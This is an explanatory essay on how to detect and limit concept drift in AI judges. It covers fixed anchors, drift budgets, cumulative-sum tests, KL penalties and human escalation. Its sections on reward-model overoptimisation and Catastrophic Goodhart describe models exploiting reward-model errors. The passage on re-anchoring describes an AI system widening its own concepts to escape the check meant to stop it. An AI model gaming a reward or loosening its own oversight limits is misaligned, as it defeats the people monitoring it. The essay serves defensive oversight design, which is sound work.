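Companies use language models to judge the output of other AI systems. If the scores fall, the system being judged may have got worse, or the judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the current judge rescore, at regular intervals, a fixed set of items that people have already scored. Changes to the system being judged can't affect these items, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones points to a change in the judge.

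Li tested this with two real changes. When Li replaced the old judge with a newer, lighter version of Gemini, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When Li prompted the judge to be stricter, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. Frequent checking requires a suitable statistical test, because a common one raised false alarms in 75% of the series with no change.

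These changes came from outside the judge and happened all at once. A judge that widened a concept through its own precedents would probably change more slowly, and Li did not test one. Such a test would also have to give the judge the fixed items together with all its stored cases. Without those cases, the underlying model might score the items as before, even if the judge's boundary had moved when it used them.

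## Checking new cases against the original examples

Fixed items can reveal that a judge has changed, and they can also be the standard for new decisions. Before the system decides any cases, its operator chooses positive and negative anchor examples and writes down the reason for each verdict. The reviewer then compares every proposed case with those anchors, however many cases the system has already accepted, and records which original features the new case lacks. Accepted cases go into a separate file and do not become anchors.

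The consent chain shows the difference. Both rules in the table allow a change of one feature, but they count from different places.

| Proposed case | Features lost since C0 | At most one change from the previous case | At least three of the four features remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Free refusal | Accept | Accept |
| C2 | Free refusal, specific question | Accept | Reject |
| C3 | Free refusal, specific question, active yes | Accept | Reject |
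| C4 | All four | Accept | Reject |

The second rule stops the chain at C2. It also rules out C4 whether or not anyone has accepted C3, so the company can't justify C4 by arguing that it already infers agreement from behaviour.

### Why the number of steps stops mattering

If the reviewer accepts only cases within a distance r of a positive anchor, every accepted case stays within r of an anchor, however long the chain. This limit holds even when similarity judgements break the triangle inequality, because the reviewer measures each case's distance from the anchor directly instead of adding up the distances between steps.

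Several anchors can cover a wide concept. If the triangle inequality holds, two accepted cases can differ by as much as the distance between their anchors plus 2r, but the operator chose that width at the start.

Under this procedure, a verdict depends only on the case and the original examples, so the order of the cases shouldn't matter. An operator can test this by giving the same hundred cases to two copies of a judge in different orders. If their verdicts differ by more than the judge's usual random variation, earlier decisions are influencing later ones.

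### What negative anchors and reasons add

Counting features treats them as interchangeable. Suppose a person receives notice and a specific question and could refuse freely, but never answers. The case still has three of the four features, so it passes. A negative anchor describing this case would block it, with a reason such as "silence doesn't show whether the person agreed or missed the question".

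Negative anchors also limit how the positive ones can be interpreted. Suppose each feature is either present or absent, and adding a feature never turns consent into non-consent. If the only anchors are C0 and a negative case with none of the features, 166 different rules fit both, from requiring all four features to requiring at least one. If the operator adds four negative anchors, each lacking a different single feature, only the rule requiring all four features fits. An operator who thinks that C1, one of these four cases, is consent can make it a positive anchor and keep the other three as negative ones. Then only the rule requiring notice, a specific question and an active yes fits.

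The most useful negative anchors are near misses. Suppose a reviewer judges each charge in the example of the company that charges people for refusing by the closer anchor. With a positive anchor at $0 and a negative one at $1,000, the boundary is $500. Moving the negative anchor to $20 lowers the boundary to $10.

Experiments with CoinRun, a simple video game, support separating features that usually occur together. An agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, agents learned to go right and ignored the coin if it was somewhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this error became less likely as more training levels had the coin in a random place. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find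 coins anywhere. A few well-chosen anchors may therefore help a lot, although the position of a coin is much simpler than the freedom to refuse.

Without a recorded reason for an anchor, the reviewer has to decide which similarities count. Someone could then defend C3 by pointing out that it resembles C0 in some new respect, such as using the same screen in the same app. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with the work of judges, draws a distinction similar to the one between reasons and examples: a case's holding supplies a rule for later cases, and its facts show how the rule applies. A reason can also apply to cases that nobody foresaw. If the reason for C0 is that the company must ask people and not guess, it counts against C4 even if its author had never heard of predictive models. But people can stretch the words of a reason too, so reviewers need both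 the reasons and the examples.

### When the original features come apart

Features that define a concept often stop occurring together because the world changes. Franklin and colleagues call this *model splintering* and give the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay always followed. Modern surgery made it possible to stop a heart without these effects, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. As a remedy, they propose concept extrapolation, which extends the concept to the new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

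An anchor check can detect splintering, because the list of lost features shows when features that used to occur together no longer do. It can't show which feature the concept should follow. In episode 18 of the AI safety podcast *AXRP* (2022), Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, says that an old concept sometimes has one clear successor and sometimes several. "Temperature", for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot or cold people feel.

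When the original examples have several plausible readings, Armstrong suggests acting only where all of them agree. For example, a company could use someone's data only if every reading allowed it. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that two readings might demand opposite things in a new situation, so that no action would satisfy both. Armstrong replied that such a reversal should leave some trace in people's existing preferences, but he also called conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method".

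New cases have to be compared with the original examples because a chain of extensions can hide a choice between two meanings. Suppose a company asks people for consent, and everyone who says yes at first has also read a notice. The company then moves to a database that stores only the answers, and "consent" comes to mean "said yes". If later records include people who said yes without any notice, the meaning already seems settled. A reviewer who returns to the original examples will see that they fit two concepts, one that requires notice and one that doesn't.

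Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm for concept extrapolation on the video game CoinRun. They trained agents on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and tested them on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Extrapolation, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
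| Extrapolation, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The extrapolating agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared the agent's observations with the original examples and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could then choose between the goals by picking one of two pictures. This choice added about six percentage points, which suggests that a little well-timed human judgement can be valuable. However, the algorithm is proprietary, and the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The experiment also used only one game and tested a single change of setting rather than a chain of changes.

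### Judging from written cases

Other methods give a judge written cases to work from. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposes that, where general principles are ambiguous or conflict, people or language models find past cases that might be relevant, select the ones that count as precedents, and use them to reach a decision. Whether this prevents drift depends on whether the collection of cases stays fixed. If each new decision is added to it, later decisions can rest on earlier extensions instead of the original cases.

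*UDHRBench* (2026) uses four language models to judge answers to questions about human rights, and compares their verdicts with people's on 3,356 question-answer pairs. In one version, each judge receives four examples. The judges never receive their own or each other's earlier evaluations, so no verdict can become a precedent. But the main comparison leaves out answers that people had marked as only partially aligned, where a concept would be most likely to widen. The researchers analyse these borderline answers separately.

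Showing anchors to a judge is probably not enough. The students who read about Finland had the four original decisions in front of them, and a closer precedent still changed their verdicts. Anchor checking therefore requires hiding recent verdicts as well as showing the original examples. Very clear positive anchors might also make a judge refuse too much, as clearer past cases did in the experiments by Yao and colleagues. Near-miss anchors on both sides of the boundary might reduce that problem, but this would need testing.

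### Objections to relying on anchors

A new case may resemble no anchor at all. A system that always copies the nearest anchor's verdict would then be guessing, so it is better to give no verdict and send the case to a person. That person won't find the answer in the anchors either. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that courts have to balance competing interests when existing rules and precedents don't settle a case. Checking a case against the anchors can reveal that it needs this kind of judgement, which is easy to miss in previous-step review because there is always a similar recent case to compare it with.

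Anchors can also preserve an original mistake. The metal hips from before 1976 were poor standards for a new implant, and a court that kept strictly to the mail coach case would have rejected MacPherson's claim. Armstrong's moral example in the podcast is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he regards as a successful extension although it seems to contradict what the phrase's writers intended. An anchor check would have flagged votes for women as a large departure, so a flag should prompt an argument about the change, not settle it. That argument should use tests such as whether the new case still serves the original purpose. Recorded reasons give critics something to examine. If doctors had written that a stopped heart counts as death *because nobody recovers from it*, the first successful restart would have shown that the anchor needed revision.

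The judge may also interpret the anchors using the concept that has already drifted. Someone who has approved hundreds of cases like C3 may look at C0 and see mainly a person who received a notice, because her recent cases share that feature. The operator can give the anchors to a new reviewer, or to a copy of the model with no stored cases, and ask for a comparison before revealing any recent verdicts. It can also slip disguised anchors into the normal queue to check whether the usual judge still gives the original verdicts. The anchors should be full records of what happened, since the experiments on agent memory showed how easily a summary can become broader than the event.

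These measures can't provide a reader unaffected by the drift if it has already reached everyone. New employees may have learned the wider meaning of "consent" elsewhere, and a new model may have learned it from its predecessor's labels. An operator could keep an old copy of the model for comparison, but only if the provider continues to offer it.

The similarity measure may also miss the feature that matters. If everyone in the original examples was an adult, nobody may have thought to list age. A ten-year-old who receives notice, says yes to a specific question and could refuse freely would then score four out of four. Franklin and colleagues describe a medical system that detected chest drains in images, which doctors insert to treat collapsed lungs, rather than the collapsed lungs themselves. The system looked accurate because the two nearly always appeared together.

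Nobody can list every feature in advance. Armstrong illustrates this with images that show the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but every curve of each digit could also serve as a feature. He argues that new, unlabelled examples show which features matter in practice, because features that always occurred together in the original examples can occur separately in the new ones. A reviewer can likewise regularly ask what is true of every positive anchor but false of the new case, including things not on her list. When the first child appears in the queue, she would then notice that every positive anchor is an adult. Somebody would still have to decide which differences matter, since the child may also be the first person in the queue with a particular surname.

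### Who may replace the anchors

If anchors can be wrong, someone needs the power to replace them, and that power can let the concept drift again. Suppose the company is allowed to accept a case that has lost at most one feature of its current positive anchor. It accepts C1 and makes it the new anchor. C2 has lost only one feature of C1, so it passes and becomes the next anchor. After the company has replaced the anchor three times, C4 passes as well.

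If each check allows a distance r and the company re-anchors k times, the concept can move up to (k + 1)r from its original anchor. If every accepted case becomes the new anchor, this is the same as reviewing each case against the previous one, with r as the step limit. Keeping the old anchors while adding new positive ones doesn't prevent this drift if a case only has to be close to one of them. US medical device law has this weakness, because a newly cleared device can serve as a predicate while older predicates remain available.

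Negative anchors make it harder to re-anchor unnoticed. If the company wants C3 as a positive anchor, it has to explain why continued use of the service shows agreement when an existing negative anchor excludes silence. The operator should check every proposed anchor against the full original set for conflicts like this one. It should also keep the first anchors permanently and continue to report the distance from them after adopting new ones, so that re-anchoring never hides the total change.

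The decision to re-anchor a concept should belong to someone who does not gain from widening it, and the argument for re-anchoring should not rely on the intermediate cases. An AI system should not re-anchor its own concepts, since it could then grant itself the extension that the check was meant to stop. Even with these rules, a series of well-argued re-anchorings could move a concept far from its original meaning. But people would at least know they were changing it, and a drift budget could limit the total change.

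### Audit results need a fixed reference too

If a judge gives the right verdict on every anchor in January, that is evidence about the judge the company tested, which may not be the one it uses in June. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined this problem by repeating an audit of language models over 13 months. The models read a startup pitch in which only the founder's name, gender and university varied, then decided whether to invest and how much.

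Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two of them, and a hosting platform had withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. With the same prompts, its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French over White American names had fallen from 0.30 to zero. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the preference for elite universities was almost unchanged at 0.38.

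Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years (p = 0.005), but no single change passed the strictest statistical test. Facchini also developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is therefore moderate. The loss of the other three models is certain, and it matters because some rules rely on old audits. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

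The bias outlasted the audited models. All 16 runs, covering models from five providers, favoured founders from elite universities. But the bias could take a different form in a successor. DeepSeek's older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at amounts would have reported an improvement.

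Facchini calls the underlying problem *evidence anchoring*. An audit result is tied to one model on one date, but the rule it supports applies to whatever model the organisation is using. The provider decides when to replace the audited model, and the responses may not reveal the change. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in a changelog. None of the providers promised more than six months' notice before retiring a model. In both cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, the provider promised six months and gave three.

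The records kept from an original audit limit what a later one can establish. Facchini had kept the exact prompts from 2025, which rules out a change in the questions. But the software had not stored which model answered, so Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed the way it served GPT-4.1 or replaced the model behind the name. A company that checks its consent judge against anchors should save the prompt, the date, the model version and any stored cases the judge could read. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a provider announces a replacement or the version record changes. Because some changes are unannounced, the company should also rerun its anchors at regular intervals.

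## Limits on total drift and when to call in a human

A drift budget can limit either how far an accepted case may lie from the anchor examples (a *displacement budget*) or the sum of all the step sizes (a *path budget*). In the consent chain, a displacement budget of two features sends C3 to a human.

### Counting distance or counting movement

The two budgets give different results when a concept shifts back and forth. Suppose the company sometimes closes the accounts of people who refuse (C1) and sometimes lets them refuse without penalty.

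| Sequence of accepted cases | Path length | Displacement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| C0, C1, C2, C3, C4 | 4 | 4 |
| C0, C1, C2, C1, C2 | 4 | 2 |
| C0, C1, C0, C1, C0 | 4 | 0 |

A path budget of three stops all of these sequences at the fourth step, while a displacement budget of two stops only the one that moves straight toward C4.

If the triangle inequality holds, a path budget also limits displacement, and it requires only a running total of step sizes. But it stops harmless chains too. In the earlier example with steps of 0.08, a path budget of 0.5 ends every chain after six steps, although a random chain typically takes about 39 steps to get that far from its start. Measurement errors also use up the budget. If the measured position of each case has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, two identical cases appear about 0.023 apart on average, so the total passes 0.5 after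 23 such comparisons without any real movement.

A path budget therefore makes sense mainly where going back doesn't repair the harm. Each time the company returns to C1, more people lose a free choice, and restoring C0 afterwards doesn't help them.

A displacement budget should apply to every accepted case, not only the newest, and reports should give the largest displacement so far. If the system accepts C4 and the next case is an ordinary C0, the newest case has a displacement of zero, but C4 is still in memory as a precedent.

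### Detecting many small shifts

Measured distances are noisy, so a single high value may be an error, while a run of slightly high values may be real drift. The statistician E. S. Page dealt with this problem in 1954 by adding up deviations instead of testing each one separately. In his *cumulative-sum test*, Xₙ is the latest measurement, μ₀ is its expected value when nothing has changed, and

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + Xₙ − μ₀ − k)

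The sum starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero when measurements vary only as much as usual. If the sum would become negative, it resets to zero, which discards old evidence that all was well. The best k is half the shift the user wants to detect. With that k, no other test with the same false alarm rate detects the shift sooner on average.

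*Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures (Bourazas, 2026), gives an example with ten samples from a stable process followed by ten whose true average is higher by a fifth of a standard deviation of the individual values. Testing each sample alone does not detect the change. The cumulative test raises an alarm at the 13th sample, the third after the change. This is sooner than usual, since the approximation in the same lectures gives an average delay of about 22 samples. The advantage over single tests is still large. According to JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, an ordinary chart takes 44 samples on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a cumulative chart takes about 10.

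Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The table uses thresholds from Bourazas's lectures with k = 0.5, and delays calculated from the approximation. All shifts are in standard deviations of a single measurement.

| Threshold h | Average measurements between false alarms | Average delay for a shift of 1 | Average delay for a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.225 | 50 | 4.8 | 11 |
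| 3.502 | 200 | 7.4 | 22 |
| 5.071 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 39 |

Raising the threshold from lowest to highest makes false alarms 20 times rarer, but it roughly doubles the detection delay for the larger shift and more than triples it for the smaller one.

A cumulative test limits drift only if it uses the right measurements. If the operator gives it the size of each step, with an expected value of zero and an allowance of 0.1, an extender who takes steps of 0.08 never moves the running sum above zero, however far the concept drifts. If the operator instead gives it each case's distance from the anchor, the same steps produce measurements of 0.08, 0.16, 0.24 and so on. The sum starts to rise at the second case and reaches 0.72 by the fifth. Apart from noise, only drift that stays within 0.1 of the anchor can then escape detection indefinitely.

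The test also assumes that measurements are independent, but neighbouring cases in a chain resemble each other. In Bourazas's example, a test designed to give a false alarm every 200 measurements gives one every 38 when half of each deviation carries over to the next. The standard remedy is to predict each measurement from the previous one and test only the prediction error. This can hide slow drift, because the more heavily the prediction relies on the previous measurement, the closer its error comes to the difference between neighbours, which is what a reviewer sees when comparing each case only with the previous one.

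### Distance limits in model training

AI developers have more experience with such limits than anyone else, because a similar problem arises when they train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict their choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. As the language model changes, its answers grow less like the ones people compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate from those comparisons to unfamiliar cases.

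Developers usually measure the change with *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a new model P and a reference model Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

summed over all possible outputs x. It is zero if the two models give every output the same probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If a model used to accept 10% of borderline consent cases and now accepts 50%, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats.

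KL divergence, like squared distance, violates the triangle inequality. If the acceptance rate rises from 10% to 50% in four equal steps, the divergences of the steps add up to only 0.12 nats, less than a quarter of the divergence between the starting and final rates. Taking square roots first removes most of the discrepancy (the four steps then total 0.67, compared with 0.71 for the direct change), so a path budget should add up the square roots.

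Some training methods limit each update, and others limit the distance from the start. PPO, a widely used algorithm, discourages each new version from moving far from a recent one. This controls the speed of change, like previous-step review. A *KL penalty* instead subtracts β × D(P‖Q) from the reward, where Q is usually the model at the start of this training and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the reference is most often static, although it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same training. The penalty sets no maximum distance, so a high enough reward can still outweigh it and allow a large change. Developers often adjust β to keep the divergence near a target, which makes the penalty act more like a limit on total drift.

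Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation moves a language model's outputs further from where they started. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its scores. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models. At first the large model's scores for the answers rose, but later they fell while the smaller model's scores kept rising.

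One method they studied produces n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true improvement followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty strength). The improvement is greatest at d = α/2β and has disappeared at d = α/β. At four times the best divergence, the answers are therefore no better than at the start. The researchers chose this formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a slower decline.

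When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Because KL divergence is roughly a squared distance, the distance itself grew in proportion to the number of updates, as it does in a directed chain. Adding the penalty, like stopping training early, kept the model closer to the start but did not make the answers better at any given distance. PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but they did not know why. They warned that these results might depend on their training settings.

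The same rise and fall appears in methods that don't train a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Later work also suggests how large the budget should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that under simplified assumptions the improvement can't exceed

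σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of human comparisons, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and σ is the spread of true quality. Distance beyond the logarithmic term can't bring further improvement and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. If the number of relevant comparisons, pM, rises from a thousand to a million, the useful budget grows only from 7.6 to 14.5 nats. Formulas of this shape fitted their experiments well, though a large model again took the place of people. If concepts behave similarly, a company with a thousand times as many anchor examples could justify a somewhat larger drift budget, but nowhere near a thousand times larger.

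### Where distance limits fail

A small average distance can hide a few extreme cases. Suppose a model gives a certain answer once in a million responses, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006 nats. If the reward model overrates that answer by a million points, the average score rises by about a thousand points, even though almost every answer is unchanged.

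Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can happen whenever the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially. Some models can then score arbitrarily high while staying very close to the starting model and being no better than it. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, a KL penalty does allow real improvement. The two reward models they tested appeared light-tailed. Using the highest-scoring text they found for one in a hundred answers would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence for a tiny gain, so they showed that catastrophic failure is possible but did not observe it. For a concept, the budget should therefore apply to each case as well as to the average.

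Aouad and colleagues describe a preset divergence budget as a consensus recipe, but Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that several recent models were trained without a KL penalty on tasks where a program can check the answer. On other tasks, training without a penalty can make a model much worse. When they trained a small model on school mathematics with another language model as the judge, its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without any limit, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty. It rose further, to 67.8%, with a method that doesn't limit distance but steers training away from places where a slight change in the model would change the score sharply.

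The same researchers tested re-anchoring in training by periodically replacing the reference model with the current one. They compared the results on summaries of online posts. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the trained model's summary above a reference summary.

| Starting model | Fixed reference | Reference replaced periodically |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
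| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On a second dataset, the fixed reference did better in two of three comparisons. Mathematically, the best attainable model after four rounds of replacing the reference is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty a quarter as strong, so replacing it loosens the overall limit. But weakening the penalty alone did not produce the same gains. Ackermann and colleagues think each round helped because it lasted long enough for training to settle where the reward model was more accurate.

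NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that a fixed reference can hold back useful learning. The developers replaced the reference when progress stalled or when results on test problems got worse, and one replacement restored coding performance after a sharp drop. These results are a fair argument against keeping the first anchor forever. However, the training used tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software could check whether the model's answers were still correct, and a company that replaces its anchor for consent has no such check.

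### When the yardstick changes

A measure of total drift is meaningful only if the measurements at the start and the end mean the same thing. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how locally successful adjustments, made under pressure to save money or effort, can together move an organisation towards unacceptable risk. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, turned part of this idea into measurements for software. The method measures total movement from a fixed reference point. It also records when engineers split, replace or merge components, because these changes can alter what a counter counts.

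In eight recorded runs, a monitor measured the share of attempts to reach a service that were retries. One version of the monitor kept its original list of components, while two others updated the list as the software changed. The version with the fixed list could make only 129 of 362 assessments, and in 48 of those 129 it was wrong about whether the software had exceeded its limit. The updated versions made 304 assessments, all correct. The measuring scheme can therefore change while the reference point stays fixed.

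The same problem could arise with consent. If the company replaces "notice" on its feature list with "notice by email" and "notice in the app", a case without any notice now lacks two features instead of one. Someone has to record how the two lists correspond, or the budget will mean something different. That person also gains some power over the concept, because a generous correspondence could hide drift. In Krasnovsky's experiments, people declared the correspondences in advance, so the results don't show how often such records are wrong.

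Limits can also move. Krasnovsky separates the two kinds of change with

change in margin = change in limit − change in measured state

Suppose the system is at C2 with a displacement budget of two, so the margin is zero. If the company then raises the budget to three and the system accepts C3, the margin is still zero. A report that gave only the margin would show no change, although both the concept and the rule had loosened. Krasnovsky's monitor also withholds its assessment when it can't match old and new components. A drift monitor should do the same and refer the case to a human, because the concept may have drifted even if the monitor can't measure it.

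### Limits written into rules

The FDA's *predetermined change control plans* set advance limits on changes to a medical device. A company describes specific updates to an algorithm and, once it has permission, can make them without a new review each time. The plan specifies which kinds of change are allowed and which tests they must pass, but it doesn't set a numerical limit on how far the algorithm can move from the original.

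Congress added these plans to US device law in December 2022, with a rule that prevents one kind of chain. If a company changes a device under its plan, the predicate must be the version the FDA cleared before those changes, not the changed version. Ten updates under a plan therefore don't move the reference point. It can still move if the company obtains a new clearance for the changed device, which requires another review. Almarie and colleagues read the small number of plans in 2024 as a sign that manufacturers are unsure how to use them.

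In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed for safety. A new assessment was due after either a fourfold increase in *effective compute* or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better training methods.

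If each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, no release comes near a fourfold increase over its predecessor. Measured from the last full assessment, however, the increases are 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 times, so the fourth release triggers a new assessment. The time limit covers improvements that the compute measure misses. Each assessment then becomes the new starting point, but the total change stays visible as long as every assessment uses the same danger thresholds. A developer can revise those thresholds too, so a public record of each revision is as important as the test results.

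### What the human should see

A case should go to a human when it exceeds the displacement budget, resembles no anchor, or conflicts with a negative anchor. When the cumulative test raises an alarm, a human should review a sample of recent cases, since no single case caused it. A new model, a new feature list or a missing measurement should also lead to a review. Until the human decides, the system should treat the case as outside the concept, so that a delay in review doesn't admit it by default.

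When the system escalates C3, the reviewer should see the full records of C0 and C3 side by side. In C0, a person answered a specific question and could refuse freely, while in C3, a person received a notice and kept using the service. The reviewer can then judge whether C3 is consent in the sense that C0 established. If she saw only C2 and C3, she would be a previous-step reviewer, comparing someone who clicked to accept general terms with someone who kept using the service after a notice.

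The human reviewer should give a first verdict before she sees C1, C2 or the system's argument. She can then check the steps between for real evidence. If she changes her mind, she should write down which fact changed it, and the earlier acceptance of C2 does not count as one.

Approving C3 in one case should not make it an anchor or a precedent. Suppose a bank notifies its customers about a new fraud check, and delaying the check would put their money at risk. A reviewer may allow the bank to go ahead without deciding that silence is consent in general. Disinterested people who did not approve the individual cases should decide separately whether to re-anchor. Re-anchoring should also count against a lifetime budget measured from the first anchors. With a displacement budget of one and a lifetime budget of two, the company could make C1 its new anchor and then accept C2, but C3 would exceed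 the lifetime budget even if C2 had also become an anchor. Only a higher authority, such as a regulator or the company's board, should be able to raise the lifetime budget.

### What a rollback has to undo

If the human rejects C3 after the system has already accepted similar cases, restoring the written definition is not enough, as the experiment with a restored self-description suggested. The operator also has to remove or relabel those cases in the system's memory, along with any notes that summarise them. If the verdicts served as training labels, the operator has to retrain or replace the models that learned from them. The company has to stop using data it obtained under the wider concept and notify other systems that received a "consented" label.

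Tallam argues that delay makes each of these repairs harder. A changed description affects what an agent stores, and what it stores can affect later training. Reviews should therefore happen at least as often as updates to the deepest part of the system that can still change. If a model is retrained weekly on its own verdicts, a quarterly review could come after a dozen rounds of training.

The cumulative test can help the operator decide where to begin, because the last time its sum was zero is an estimate of when the shift started. In Bourazas's example, the estimate is sample 8, but the true change came at sample 11. An estimate that is too early leads to some extra checking, which is safer than missing affected cases. To test the repair, the operator can give the same cases to the restored system and to a clean copy that never saw the rejected extensions. If their verdicts still differ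 by more than random variation would explain, some effect of those extensions remains.

### How the threshold sets the workload

Suppose the system decides 10,000 cases a day. Of these, 9,000 have all four features of consent, 700 lack one, 200 lack two, 80 lack three and 20 lack all four. A proper comparison takes ten minutes, and a reviewer spends six hours a day on comparisons.

| Displacement budget | Cases sent to a human each day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
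|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 167 | 28 |
| 1 | 300 | 50 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 17 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 1 |

A budget of one is stricter than a budget of two only if the company hires the six extra reviewers. With three reviewers, each case would get 3.6 minutes, which is hardly enough to read two full records. The reviewers should also see a random sample of cases below the limit, since the feature list may miss something important. At a budget of two, sampling fifty of these cases a day would increase the reviewers' workload by half.

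Alarms from the cumulative test create work too. If the company tracks 50 concepts and measures each once a day, a threshold that gives a false alarm every 200 measurements will give one every four days. Raising the threshold to give a false alarm every 1,000 measurements reduces this to one every 20 days, but detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes about three days longer on average.

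Drift increases the reviewers' workload. If cases like C3 grow from 80 to 500 a day, reviewers receive 520 cases instead of 100. The easiest way to clear the queue is to raise the budget to three, which immediately cuts it to 20 but exempts cases like C3 from review, as the extender was pushing for. The people who manage the queue should therefore not have the authority to change the budget. When the queue grows suddenly, they should find out why before anyone discusses changing the budget.

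### When the reviewers drift as well

The human reviewer's concept can drift too. The experiments on people suggest that close precedents and the mix of recent cases both affect judgement. An escalation queue may make this worse, because it contains only unusual cases. After a month in which nearly every case lacks three or four features, a case that lacks only two might look like a model of good practice.

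The design limits the damage even if this happens. A reviewer who has grown lenient will wrongly accept some of the cases that reach her, but as long as her approvals don't become anchors or precedents, the system will still stop at C2 in the cases it decides alone. Comparing each case with C0 also gives her a clear example to check against, although she may come to read C0 differently, as discussed in the objections to anchors.

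Reviewers new to the chain provide an independent check. Suppose experienced reviewers approve 60 out of 100 randomly chosen escalated cases, and newcomers approve 40 out of another 100. If the two groups shared the same standard, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 tests. To reliably detect a gap of only five percentage points, each group would have to judge about 1,600 cases.

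When experienced reviewers and newcomers disagree, either group may be right. Experienced reviewers may know that a type of notice works well, while newcomers may know only the written definition. The operator could ask both groups to explain their decisions on the disputed cases and send those explanations to someone outside the team, such as a customer representative. Newcomers also gain experience quickly. One who judges 20 escalated cases a day will have seen 400 after 20 working days, so the company needs to keep bringing in people from outside the queue.
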